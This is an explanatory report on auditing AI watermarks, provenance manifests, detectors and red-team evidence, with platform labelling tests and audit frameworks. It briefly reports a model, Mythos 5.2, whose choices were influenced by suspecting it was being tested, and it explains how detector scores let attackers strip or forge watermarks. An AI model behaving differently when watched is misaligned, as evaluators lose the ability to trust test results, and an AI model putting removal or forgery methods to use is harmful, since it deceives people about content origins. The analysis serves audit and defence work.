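| It adds no hidden characters | Inspection of the text, character by character | Anyone |
| It doesn't make the text worse | Matched outputs with and without the watermark | Outsiders, if the provider supplies the outputs |
| It survives light editing | Editing tests on the detector the provider really uses | Outsiders, if the provider lets them use it |
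| Nobody can trace it to a customer | Inspection of how the provider assigns its secret keys | An auditor with access to the provider's systems |

For the two middle claims, a provider could produce matched outputs by changing one setting, and existing detectors already compute a score before converting it to a yes or no. Nemecek and colleagues therefore treat the lack of evidence as the providers' choice.

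A customer may not even be able to check whether a product has a watermark. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small European game asked whether Google watermarks text from the Gemini API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model). The developer has to mark the game's text under Article 50 unless Google already does so. Someone who appeared to be Google staff replied that the text carried no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one, but later apologised and wrote that it did carry one. The developers in the thread couldn't test either answer. One of them asked for written confirmation, and a later reply pointed to Google's official documentation and warned that forum replies are not legal advice.

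### One key or one per customer

The hardest claim to check is Anthropic's statement that nothing in its watermark or key would let anyone recover information about a user. Some users suspect otherwise, and neither side can prove its case from the text.

SynthID-Text, as Google published it, hides no message in the text, but a company could still use it to identify a customer. Suppose Pellworth gave each of its 10,000 business customers a different key. If a confidential memo leaked, Pellworth could test it against every key and find the customer whose key matched. Pellworth could still truthfully say that the watermark carries no identifying information, because the memo would contain no name or account number.

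Tracing someone this way takes more text than ordinary detection. With a false-positive rate of 1% for each key, an unmarked memo would match about 100 customers by chance. To keep the risk of any false match at 1%, Pellworth would have to set the rate for each key at one in a million. Under the formula from Delbianco and colleagues, with the stronger of their two signals and a 5% miss rate, this stricter setting raises the amount of unedited text needed from about 440 tokens to about 1,130, which a two-page memo would provide.

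According to Nemecek and colleagues, no external test can show whether a provider uses one watermark key for all customers or a separate key for each. An outsider might get a hint by sending the same prompt from two accounts, because a fixed key makes answers to the same prompt more alike, and this should also hold across accounts that share a key. But providers vary the randomness to avoid such repetition, which would make the comparison less clear.

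Evidence of many keys would not prove tracking, because there are other reasons to use them. Mistral uses several hidden sets of keys to keep its models' answers varied. Customers who run its models on their own servers also set their own secret values and must store the keys themselves, which Mistral describes as a security measure. Mistral's public detector presumably can't recognise text marked with keys that only a customer holds.

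An auditor could settle the matter by asking Pellworth how many keys exist, who holds them and how often it replaces them, and then reading the code that selects a key for each request. If that code uses the customer's account number, Pellworth would have to explain why. The auditor would also have to confirm that the servers run the code she read, perhaps by sending requests from two test accounts and having Pellworth show her which key marked each reply.

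Her finding would quickly go out of date, since Pellworth could reassign the keys a week later. She would need a log of changes or a second visit. Auditors already have the skills, because they examine key management in other security work. As of September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no auditor with this access to a watermark provider, and no body that could conduct or accredit such an audit.

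### Five requirements

Nemecek and colleagues turn the missing evidence into five requirements:

1. Providers should release matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that gives its score and the threshold for a positive result.
2. Providers should disclose the configuration they use: the setting, its strength, and whether the watermark switches off for predictable text. If it does, they should give the threshold and the share of each type of content affected.
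3. Accredited auditors should examine key management. Detection needs rules too, covering who may use the detector, what error rates it has, and how someone can dispute a result without relying only on the provider.
4. Everyone should test by a shared protocol, with separate results for each language and type of content.
5. Providers should agree on a common way to submit a text and get back a score with stated error rates from each company's detector.

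A provider can meet the first two by itself. The rest need an auditor, an agreed protocol and somewhere for the companies to coordinate.

The second requirement matters because a customer may wrongly believe that all of a provider's output is watermarked. A provider has good reason to switch the watermark off for code, where it could do harm and is hard to detect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* provides part of what an auditor would want. It lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. If Pellworth had built its chatbot on one of these models and changed those settings, an auditor would know to test for gaps.

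A shared protocol would stop companies from choosing the test on which they score best. At present a watermark could pass one benchmark and fail another, because benchmarks use different text lengths, attacks and false-positive rates. Evidence also supports the demand for separate results by language. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations across 11 languages that found quality and detection varied by language. An overall detection rate for Pellworth could hide failures in Finnish if the detector works well in English.

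Interoperable watermark detection, which the EU code requires by February 2027, could meet part of the fifth requirement. But a single interface that returned only "yes" or "no" would give a journalist a faster answer without resolving their doubts.

### Who may use the detectors

The four providers have made quite different choices about access, above all for text.

| Provider | Detector for text | Detector for other content | What the user learns |
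|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No public tool | Public portal for images, video and audio, with a sign-in | Whether the portal found a watermark, and in which segments of a video or recording |
| Anthropic | Private preview for eligible organisations | Free checker for signed metadata in files | Whether Claude may have generated or processed the content |
| OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Public page and API for images and audio | For text, only whether an OpenAI watermark is present |
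| Mistral | Public page and API | The same tools, for signed metadata in files | Whether the content carries a mark, though perhaps only part of a flagged document is AI-generated |

Rijo reports that OpenAI decides on applications for access to its text detector case by case and keeps the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The detector's results don't identify the user, prompt or conversation. Mistral acknowledges both kinds of error but has opened its detector to everyone. This lets an accused student check a result, but it also means more teachers can get a false positive.

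Anthropic's detector preview is for organisations such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and European civil society groups. Selected companies can also use it to check their own Claude outputs. Certification bodies aren't among the examples, so a certifier who wanted to test a client's marks might have to ask the client to run the detector, and would want to watch the test.

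Google's portal is open to far more people but is poorly suited to audits. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google limits daily use, bans automated bulk checks and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. The portal recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google publishes no accuracy rates with it. To show that the portal's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, an auditor would need to test about 3,000 unmarked images without a false alarm. If she could upload 50 a day by hand, that would take two months.

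The portal also doesn't show how much of a file AI made. Constantin (2026) notes in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that a positive result covers both creation and editing. A newspaper could therefore get the same result for an AI-generated picture of an invented flood and for a photo of a real flood in which someone had brightened the sky with an AI tool.

Google has released open-source software for detecting watermarks in text, but it works only for people who run their own models with their own keys. The later reply in the forum thread describes a detection API for Google's cloud customers, which is in private preview for images. Text support is still in development and has no release date. A company that relies on Gemini's text watermarks to meet its legal duties can't confirm that they are present.

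### Open detectors and the security of the mark

A study for the European Commission (2026) on marking AI-generated text separately assesses how easily people can verify a mark and how hard it is to learn and forge one. The two aims conflict because every answer from a detector also helps an attacker learn the mark.

If Pellworth's public detector gives a score, an attacker can use it to remove a watermark. He rewords a marked article one sentence at a time, keeping only the changes that lower the score, until the article falls below the threshold. He can also forge a watermark by editing a human-written article to raise its score until the detector flags it. A detector that answers only yes or no gives him much less guidance, though he can still test finished versions.

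Google describes three options for companies that use SynthID-Text: keep the detector private, let others query it through an API, or release it for download. With an API, Pellworth can count requests and block a user who submits 500 versions of one article. If Pellworth releases the detector for download, it can no longer limit attempts.

Secrecy does little to prevent watermark removal, because an attacker can have another company's model paraphrase the text without consulting a detector. Nemecek and colleagues think providers can also publish their watermark configurations safely, because the attacks that work don't use them. Secrecy helps more against forgery, but anyone who wants an essay to carry Claude's watermark can still ask Claude to reword it. A closed detector mainly protects against forged marks on text that stays close to someone else's words, a kind of forgery that could frame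 a student.

Researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private key can make, much like a digital signature. These would prevent some forgery and let the student run her own check, but an attacker could still edit a text until the public check failed. A more immediate compromise is to give the public a limited yes-or-no service and give assessors the full score, though someone would first have to accredit those assessors.

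### What red-teamers learn from each kind of access

Red-teamers face a similar problem, since Pellworth decides how much of the system they see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries alone), white-box access (to the model's internals) and outside-the-box access (to information such as documents, data and internal test results).

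A tester can prove a failure with queries alone, but if queries alone find no failure, the result is especially hard to interpret. The tester may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer, and Pellworth could apply stricter filters to an account it knows belongs to a tester. Buying ordinary accounts under other names would guard against this selective filtering.

Testers with access to a model's internals can search for weaknesses more systematically. They can compute how small changes to a prompt would affect the model's output, and so find attacks that no person would think of. They can also train a copy of the model further to see whether it can still do what it refuses to do. Anthropic's investigators needed this kind of access to find that suspicion of being tested had influenced Mythos 5.2's choices. But the methods for reading a model's internals are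 imperfect, and an attack that depends on them may be far beyond the abilities of Pellworth's small-time fraudster.

An auditor with access to Pellworth's documents and staff can discover what Pellworth left out. Suppose version 3.1 fails on 1% of random attempts, and Pellworth commissions five exercises of 100 attempts each. Each exercise has a 37% chance of finding no failures, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five finds none. Pellworth could publish that one, accurately report 100 attempts without a failure, and not mention the others. The auditor could not discover the omission by querying version 3.1, however many queries they made, but they might discover it by finding an invoice from a second testing firm.

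| Question about version 3.1 | Queries alone | Model internals | Documents and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a customer get a phishing kit? | Yes, if a tester succeeds | Internals suggest attacks to try in the app | Only if someone has already found out |
| Could the model write one without its filters? | Only if Pellworth switches them off | Testers can run the model directly | Earlier tests may show it |
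| Did the model suspect a test? | Its written reasoning may give a clue | Better evidence, though still uncertain | Staff may know of clues in the test set-up |
| Did Pellworth omit a worse result? | No way to tell | No way to tell | Yes, if the records are complete |

An assessor checking the management claim can therefore learn more from a week with Pellworth's records than from a month with its model, but she needs both to check the misuse claim.

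### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

Readers of an audit report need to know how deeply the auditor looked. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which range from time-limited audits of particular systems (AAL-1) to continuous verification meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors (AAL-4). They propose AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

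The level describes how much confidence a reader can have in the auditor's conclusions. It doesn't rate the company's safety, so a demanding audit could still produce a highly critical report. The scale is also separate from C2PA's two assurance levels for products that sign manifests.

In a short audit, an auditor might inspect the list of keys that Pellworth provides and reasonably assume that it's complete. An audit that could withstand deception would have to find any second list that Pellworth had hidden. That takes far more access and money, which would be excessive for most chatbots but is easier to justify when checking whether a company is concealing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

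The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems independently of the developers, has written a more modest standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. For Pellworth's phishing exercise, a reader could ask whether Pellworth could change the conclusions, whether the testers saw enough to support them, and whether the report discloses the terms the testers worked under. Because an evaluation that is small in scope could still meet these conditions, meeting AEF-1 is best understood as a reason to take a report seriously, while AVERI's levels would indicate how far to trust its conclusions.

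### Who pays, chooses, publishes and accredits

Certifiers of management systems take fees from the companies they assess, but an accreditation board oversees the certifiers. If Pellworth picks and pays an auditor for its red-teaming or its watermark, there is much less to stop the auditor from trying to please Pellworth.

AISI is publicly funded, so it has no commercial reason to please developers. But it needs a developer's cooperation to test a model with its filters off, and a company that disliked the results could be less helpful next time. A customer such as a bank could also pay for testing. It would have strong reason to look for faults but little reason to share them with anyone else.

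The right to publish may matter more than the fee. If ten evaluators test the chatbot, five find serious faults, and Pellworth can veto publication, the public may see only the five clean reports. Pellworth has a legitimate interest in keeping a working attack secret until it has fixed the fault. A contract could let it delay publication for a fixed period and remove dangerous details, without letting it suppress the finding.

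Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six companies in the United States (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

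An audit in ISO's sense needs criteria before it begins, so an auditor who starts on 1 January, before the standards are ready, may have to spend the first month planning or work from the company's own criteria. The companies might also choose auditors before they know what skills the standards will require. An early start could still be useful if the auditors spend January negotiating access to systems, records and staff, which tends to take longer than expected.

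On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which would let evaluators work without a licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because its wording was "not precise enough".

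There are reasonable arguments against requiring evaluators to hold licences. Few organisations can test an advanced model well, and a licensing office might have to hire its experts from those same organisations. Strict entry rules could also shut out small research groups. But without licensing or accreditation, a company can shop around for a lenient evaluator, and nobody can bar an evaluator who repeatedly misses obvious faults. One compromise would be to let anyone test models and publish the results, and require accreditation only for reports that a company uses to meet a legal duty.

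### When staff talk to evaluators

Access to staff is of little use if they are afraid to speak. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

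The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates advanced models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

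An outsider can't decide between these accounts without seeing the messages and the policies. Someone can mishandle confidential information in a conversation with an entirely proper purpose, and a company can apply a confidentiality rule more strictly to people who make trouble. Pellworth could avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance which employees the auditor may contact, what they may show her, and who decides in doubtful cases. Without such an agreement, employees asked an awkward question by the auditor have to guess whether an honest answer could get them fired.

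## Do deployed systems do what their makers promise?

Anyone can download a picture from a public image generator and look for a mark in it without the company's cooperation, and several teams have done this since 2025. Others have uploaded marked files to social networks, or compared companies' promises with their published documents. Most of these studies are small, but they cover products people use.

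### Fifty image generators in early 2025

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators more than a year before the EU's marking duty took effect. Ten came from companies that run their own models, 30 from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The researchers made at least two images with each system, usually one of "A PhD student" and one fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the documentation and any public code, and checked the images for metadata, C2PA records and watermarks with public detectors.

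The researchers found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), five of which marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten companies with their own models used marks, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many apps ran on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which build watermarks into some of their models, yet the researchers could not detect any watermark in the apps' images. An audit of a model's developer may therefore reveal little about the apps that use the model.

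Visible labels were rarer. Four systems (8%) put one on every image, and another five let users remove it, in some cases by paying.

The true share of systems with marks may have been higher than 38%, because the researchers couldn't detect watermarks that companies hadn't disclosed. Some systems also had no download button, and saving their images another way may have removed metadata. Two images are also a small sample, since a system that marks half its images at random has a one-in-four chance of leaving both unmarked. The researchers didn't set out to test compliance. The checks that followed in August and September 2026 covered different products and questions, so they don't show how far the 38% has risen.

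### Detectors after the duty began

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies in August 2026, just after the EU and Californian rules took effect. They chose companies whose web traffic suggested more than a million monthly users. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own AI tool.

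Indicator considers the missing detectors an apparent breach of the law. This is more plausible under California's law, which applied at once, than under the EU's, which gave older systems until December. The traffic figures are also estimates, so a company near the threshold might dispute that California's law covers it.

Recognising every image is a demanding standard. Pellworth's detector has a true-positive rate of 94%, but it would still miss at least one of 20 marked images about 71% of the time. The result shows that journalists can't rely on a negative answer from most of these detectors, though the detectors may still be useful.

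### An outside test of Claude's watermark

Text is harder to check without the provider's detector. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used ordinary requests to test whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 carries the watermark Anthropic says it does.

SynthID-Text's word preferences depend on the preceding tokens, so the test changes those tokens and looks for a shift in the model's choices. Desyatirikov asked the model to write a sentence containing a number and end it with one of four fruits. If a watermark is active, changing the number's last digit should make a particular fruit more or less likely, and the direction of the change should be the same whether the sentence begins "I ate" or some other way.

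The first ten versions of the test detected no watermark on Fable, although the same method had detected one on an open model. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text doesn't mark repeated passages. Desyatirikov showed on the open model that if the software treats the user's prompt as earlier text, a number copied from the prompt counts as a repeat. The test then misses the watermark, even though it is active elsewhere.

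In the final version, Desyatirikov showed Fable a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without them. The share of answers naming the most popular fruit now varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number's last digit. On two older models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic then listed as unmarked, it varied by 7 and 12 points. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others. This broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance, so under the plan the verdict was "inconclusive".

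By November, Anthropic listed the two older models as marked. When Desyatirikov repeated the test, the variation on Sonnet 5 had risen from 12 to 47 points, in much the same pattern as on Fable and with no refusals. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence for a watermark, because the same model received the same prompts before and after. The size of the effect alone is weak evidence, since an unmarked open model varied by 59 points in a similar test.

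After thousands of requests, Desyatirikov, a skilled outsider, could conclude only that Fable probably carries a watermark. Anthropic's detector could check the same responses directly, but Desyatirikov didn't have access to it. The test found no watermark on Haiku 4.5, but that isn't good evidence of a broken promise, because earlier versions of the test had also found none on Fable.

### What platforms do with marked files

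The public may never learn that AI made a picture or video, even if the provider marked it correctly. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

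Indicator ran a larger test the same month and repeated it in March 2026. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) report another test, run after the EU duty began. They made 17 files with ten AI tools, posted them on 21 September 2026 and checked for labels 24 hours later.

| Test | What the testers posted | Platforms | Posts with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video | Eight | 1 of 8 |
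| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts with AI images and videos | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | The same five | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten tools | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 of 59 (61%) |

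The results in the last column depend heavily on which tools the testers used, so they don't necessarily show steady progress. IPTC, the body responsible for a widely used photo metadata standard, explains the March results. LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not the ordinary metadata field that Meta uses, so it recognised the files from Google and OpenAI but missed Meta's. Pinterest read both kinds but couldn't interpret Google's version of the C2PA data. Each platform therefore missed one company's files out of three and scored 67%. Both would have scored 100% on a test with only OpenAI files.

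The September results have the same weakness. Platforms labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini but only one of seven from Kling AI. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 files, far more than in March. It may well have improved, but the September files also came from a different set of tools.

Indicator's two audits provide better evidence of progress. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of the test posts in March than in October, and Google applied C2PA metadata more consistently. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator the March results showed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That seems too strong given the improvement, though a platform that misses a third of files from three well-known companies still needs to improve a lot.

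In September, the researchers also downloaded their posts to see which marks had survived. Most of the metadata was gone, but OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect their own companies' files. This supports the EU code's requirement for two layers of marking.

To estimate how often platforms label real deepfakes, which tests with known files can't show, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts in late August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. They found 43 deepfakes among posts collected with keywords such as "war" and "flood". Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48% from sampling error alone. The researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted a post only when they saw clear signs of generation or manipulation.

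Advertisers may disclose even less. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports a Resemble AI study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it benefits from finding undisclosed AI in many ads. It flagged about one file in 11, which implies a total of roughly 37,000 files. If its detector wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary files, about 340 of the 3,379 would be mistakes, but the share of the remaining files with a disclosure would still be below 0.1%. Some uses of AI in ads don't need a label, so this figure isn't a rate of lawbreaking.

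Meta has since announced that it will limit recommendations of realistic AI content on Instagram and Facebook if the creator hasn't disclosed the use of AI, as Puri (2026) reported on 4 December in *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*. Creators can appeal against incorrect detections. All the platform tests took place before this change.

### Promises to the White House

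Sixteen companies made voluntary AI commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including promises to red-team their models and to develop watermarking or provenance systems. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company using only what it had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team then settled the rest.

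The companies averaged 92% on watermarking and provenance but only 35% on red-teaming. The first figure is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84% on watermarking and provenance and about 42% on red-teaming, so the gap among them is smaller but still large.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring method. Companies tend to announce provenance systems publicly, while they do red-teaming in private. A company that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing would score zero, the same as one that did no testing. Seven of the 16 companies had published enough to get credit for internal red-teaming, and eight for using outside testers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered all the risks named in the commitments.

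A high provenance score also doesn't guarantee that the marks work. Meta scored 100%, but in March 2026 Indicator found that its AI tool apparently added no Content Credentials to images and videos. Meta marked the images in the ordinary metadata field instead, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't read.

Published red-team results can also go out of date quickly. In October, Ahmed and Doyle reran the Brennan Center's spring tests of election disinformation on six image generators (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). Only one company showed real safety improvements, so newer versions are not necessarily safer.

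### Which failures an audit would catch

Platforms left 23 of the 59 September uploads unlabelled. Five of these were Luma files in which the researchers had found no machine-readable mark. The other 18 had a readable mark when uploaded, so the platforms either didn't read it or didn't act on it. In this small sample, most of the missing labels were the platforms' fault. The survey of public posts can't show who was at fault, because nobody knows whether those files ever had marks.

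| What went wrong | Example | Would an audit of the provider catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system made no mark | Luma's files in September 2026 | Yes, if the auditor samples the output |
| The mark got lost on the way | Eight platforms removed the credentials from a Sora video | Only if the audit includes downloads and uploads |
| The mark was present but nobody showed it | LinkedIn didn't read the metadata in Meta's images | Only if the auditor tests other companies' software |
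| The company ran a test but didn't publish it | Amazon, Google and Meta got credit for red-teaming but not for reporting on it | The auditor could see the report, but the public might not |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone wouldn't rule out any of these failures, because the standard doesn't require organizations to mark outputs or publish red-team reports. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Article 50 of the EU AI Act also doesn't require a shared test for marks or an independent audit of them.

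An auditor who samples a provider's output can still miss a fault if she collects the files the wrong way. The Decoder found in a quick test that Sora's download button preserved a video's credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" removed them. If Pellworth's image generator had this fault, files taken directly from its servers would pass, so the auditor would have to save images in all the ways customers do. Indicator also found that the device used for an upload could affect whether a platform added a label, so testing from one device isn't enough.

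Pellworth can't force LinkedIn to display a label, so an auditor shouldn't fail the company if LinkedIn doesn't. She can still check whether Pellworth has made its marks easy to read. IPTC recommends putting the disclosure in both a C2PA manifest and the ordinary metadata field. IPTC has an interest in this advice because it maintains the standard for that field, but the March results support the advice.

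Wang and colleagues scored Amazon, Google and Meta, giving them credit for internal red-teaming but not for reporting on the adversarial tests that informed their decisions to release a model. An auditor might read an unpublished red-team report and find it excellent, or find that the company released the model despite serious failures, but a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which.

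### Do certified companies perform better?

None of these studies compares certified companies or products with uncertified ones, so they don't show whether certification improves marking or resistance to misuse. HITRUST's breach figures don't show this either, because they concern ordinary IT security.

The closest comparison is between companies inside and outside the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Wang and colleagues found that the Forum's six members averaged 74% across all the White House commitments, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical reports that may help its members keep such commitments, but it doesn't certify them. Its members also include some of the largest companies in the industry, which can afford more safety staff and documentation. All six also signed in the first round, in July 2023. Inflection, the only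 other company to sign then, scored 37%, so signing early doesn't seem to explain the difference, though one company is very little evidence.

The Washington Post found that YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn all removed the Content Credentials from its video, even though their owners, Google, Meta and Microsoft, sit on C2PA's steering committee. A company can join C2PA without putting any product through the Conformance Program, so this isn't a failure of certification, and a supplier's membership isn't evidence that its marks will survive.

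## How do the three kinds of evidence fit together in one audit?

When researchers posted files on social platforms in September 2026, most of the metadata disappeared, but some files kept a detectable watermark. A surviving watermark can act as a soft binding, a link back to the lost manifest, and red-teamers can test how much editing that link survives. An auditor who combines this evidence also has to deal with contradictions and check that all of it concerns the same version of the product.

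### Recovering a lost manifest

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) measured how often such a link survives. They work for a company that develops provenance software, but the company made none of the methods they tested.

Researchers marked product photographs, sound recordings and short video clips with one openly available watermark for each medium, and stored fingerprints of the same files in a registry. They altered the pictures in 35 ways, the audio in 20 and the video in 24. The changes included compression, cropping, added captions and simulated re-recording. For each altered copy, they checked whether the watermark or the fingerprint still matched the original.

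| Altered copies matched | Watermark | Fingerprint | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | 92% | 62% | 92% |

The averages give every kind of change the same weight, so they don't predict what happens to a typical file. Compression and resizing did little harm to the better image watermarks. Large crops, screenshots and rotations of 15 degrees or more defeated both methods.

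For pictures, the watermark, the fingerprint or both work on 69% of copies. The figure would be about 85% if the two failed independently, but the same changes often defeat both. Any calculation that treats two layers of marking as independent is therefore likely to be too optimistic.

The video result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used only 120 clips and tested whether each clip's watermark matched a key they already expected. A service that receives an unknown clip wouldn't know which key to expect. The audio watermark holds 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different keys, so Pellworth couldn't give each of a million recordings its own key.

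A wrong match could be worse than no match, because it attaches somebody else's history to a file. Kazempourradi and colleagues set the threshold for image fingerprints so that two unrelated pictures would match about once in ten million comparisons. With nearly 99,000 pictures in the registry, there would be about one false match for every hundred unregistered pictures looked up. If Pellworth's registry grew to ten million pictures, the same threshold would produce one false match per lookup on average.

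The image watermark's decoder also returned a valid key for 2.7% of altered pictures that had no watermark. Pellworth could catch nearly all of these false positives by checking whether the key belongs to a picture in its registry.

Pellworth should also add the watermark before it computes the fingerprint, so that the fingerprint comes from the picture it publishes. Adding a watermark changes a picture slightly, and for one standard fingerprint, the ISCC code, 62% of marked pictures no longer matched their unmarked originals. The share of altered copies found using the ISCC code fell from 47% to 19% when the registry held fingerprints of the unmarked pictures.

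Most of these tests represent ordinary handling. The results were much worse against an attacker who knows the fingerprinting method. Changes too small to see defeated every fingerprint based on a neural network. With one of them, small changes also made 87% of unrelated pictures match a target the attacker had chosen. Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that a soft-binding match should count only as a pointer to a candidate manifest, which someone then has to confirm. If Pellworth claims its manifests are recoverable, an auditor should ask for separate recovery rates for ordinary edits and deliberate attacks.

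### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A manifest can pass validation even when the file's watermark contradicts it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment in which 500 AI-generated pictures carried a manifest that described only human editing and a watermark that identified them as AI-generated, and both signals passed their own checks.

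The researchers submitted one of these pictures to the public Content Credentials Verify tool. The tool displayed the picture as AI-generated when it had an honest manifest, but as edited by a person when it had the misleading one. It did warn that it didn't recognise the signer, because the researchers had used their own certificate, but it couldn't read the watermark.

The remedy is to run both checks and compare the answers.

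| Manifest | AI watermark | What an assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | The two signals agree |
| Valid, doesn't disclose AI | Found | The signals conflict, and someone has to investigate |
| Valid, doesn't disclose AI | Not found | The history depends on the manifest alone |
| Missing or invalid | Found | AI was probably involved, but the history is unknown |
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Almost nothing, if the file came from the internet |

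This joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with a contradiction, some of which had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. But the 3,500 images were versions of only 500 pictures, so the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.6%. The researchers also used a single, unusually robust watermark and controlled both the signing and the detection. If a weaker watermark had disappeared during editing, the joint check would have found no conflict and missed the misleading manifest.

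The test didn't include genuine photographs with valid manifests, which are the images a newspaper would least want to flag by mistake. If a detector wrongly finds a watermark in 0.1% of genuine photographs, an agency that checks 100,000 of them will get about 100 false conflicts.

A conflict between the manifest and the watermark doesn't show which one is wrong. The manifest may be misleading, someone may have copied the watermark onto a real photograph, or both signals may be accurate. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. A validator that reads only the watermark may label the whole picture as AI-generated, and the attacker can use that label to discredit the photograph. If the validator also shows the original picture and the edited area, a viewer can see that the change was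 trivial.

Pellworth's auditor has a simpler task because she can take pictures directly from the company's servers. Both signals should show that those pictures are AI-generated, so a conflict between them points to a fault in Pellworth's marking or its detector.

### Which combinations justify high confidence

*Media Integrity and Authentication* also works out which results a validator should trust. Its authors considered a file that a provider creates and signs in a secure cloud, with a manifest, a watermark and a stored fingerprint. Allowing for attacks and errors, they found 60 possible combinations of results from the three checks. Only 20 justify high confidence, and those 20 come down to two situations:

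1. The file has a valid manifest, and its hash matches the file.
2. The file has lost its manifest, but the watermark leads to a stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

High confidence here means that the file is the one the provider signed and that nobody has altered the provider's assertions. A watermark alone can't establish this because it survives many kinds of editing, and a fingerprint can't because it is designed to tolerate changes. Microsoft's researchers still consider fingerprints useful to forensic investigators.

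The second situation covers only a file whose metadata someone has stripped without changing the picture. If a platform also compresses the picture, the hash no longer matches. Most of the copies that Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered had changed in this way, so under Microsoft's rule they would count as low-confidence results, even where the watermark led to the right manifest.

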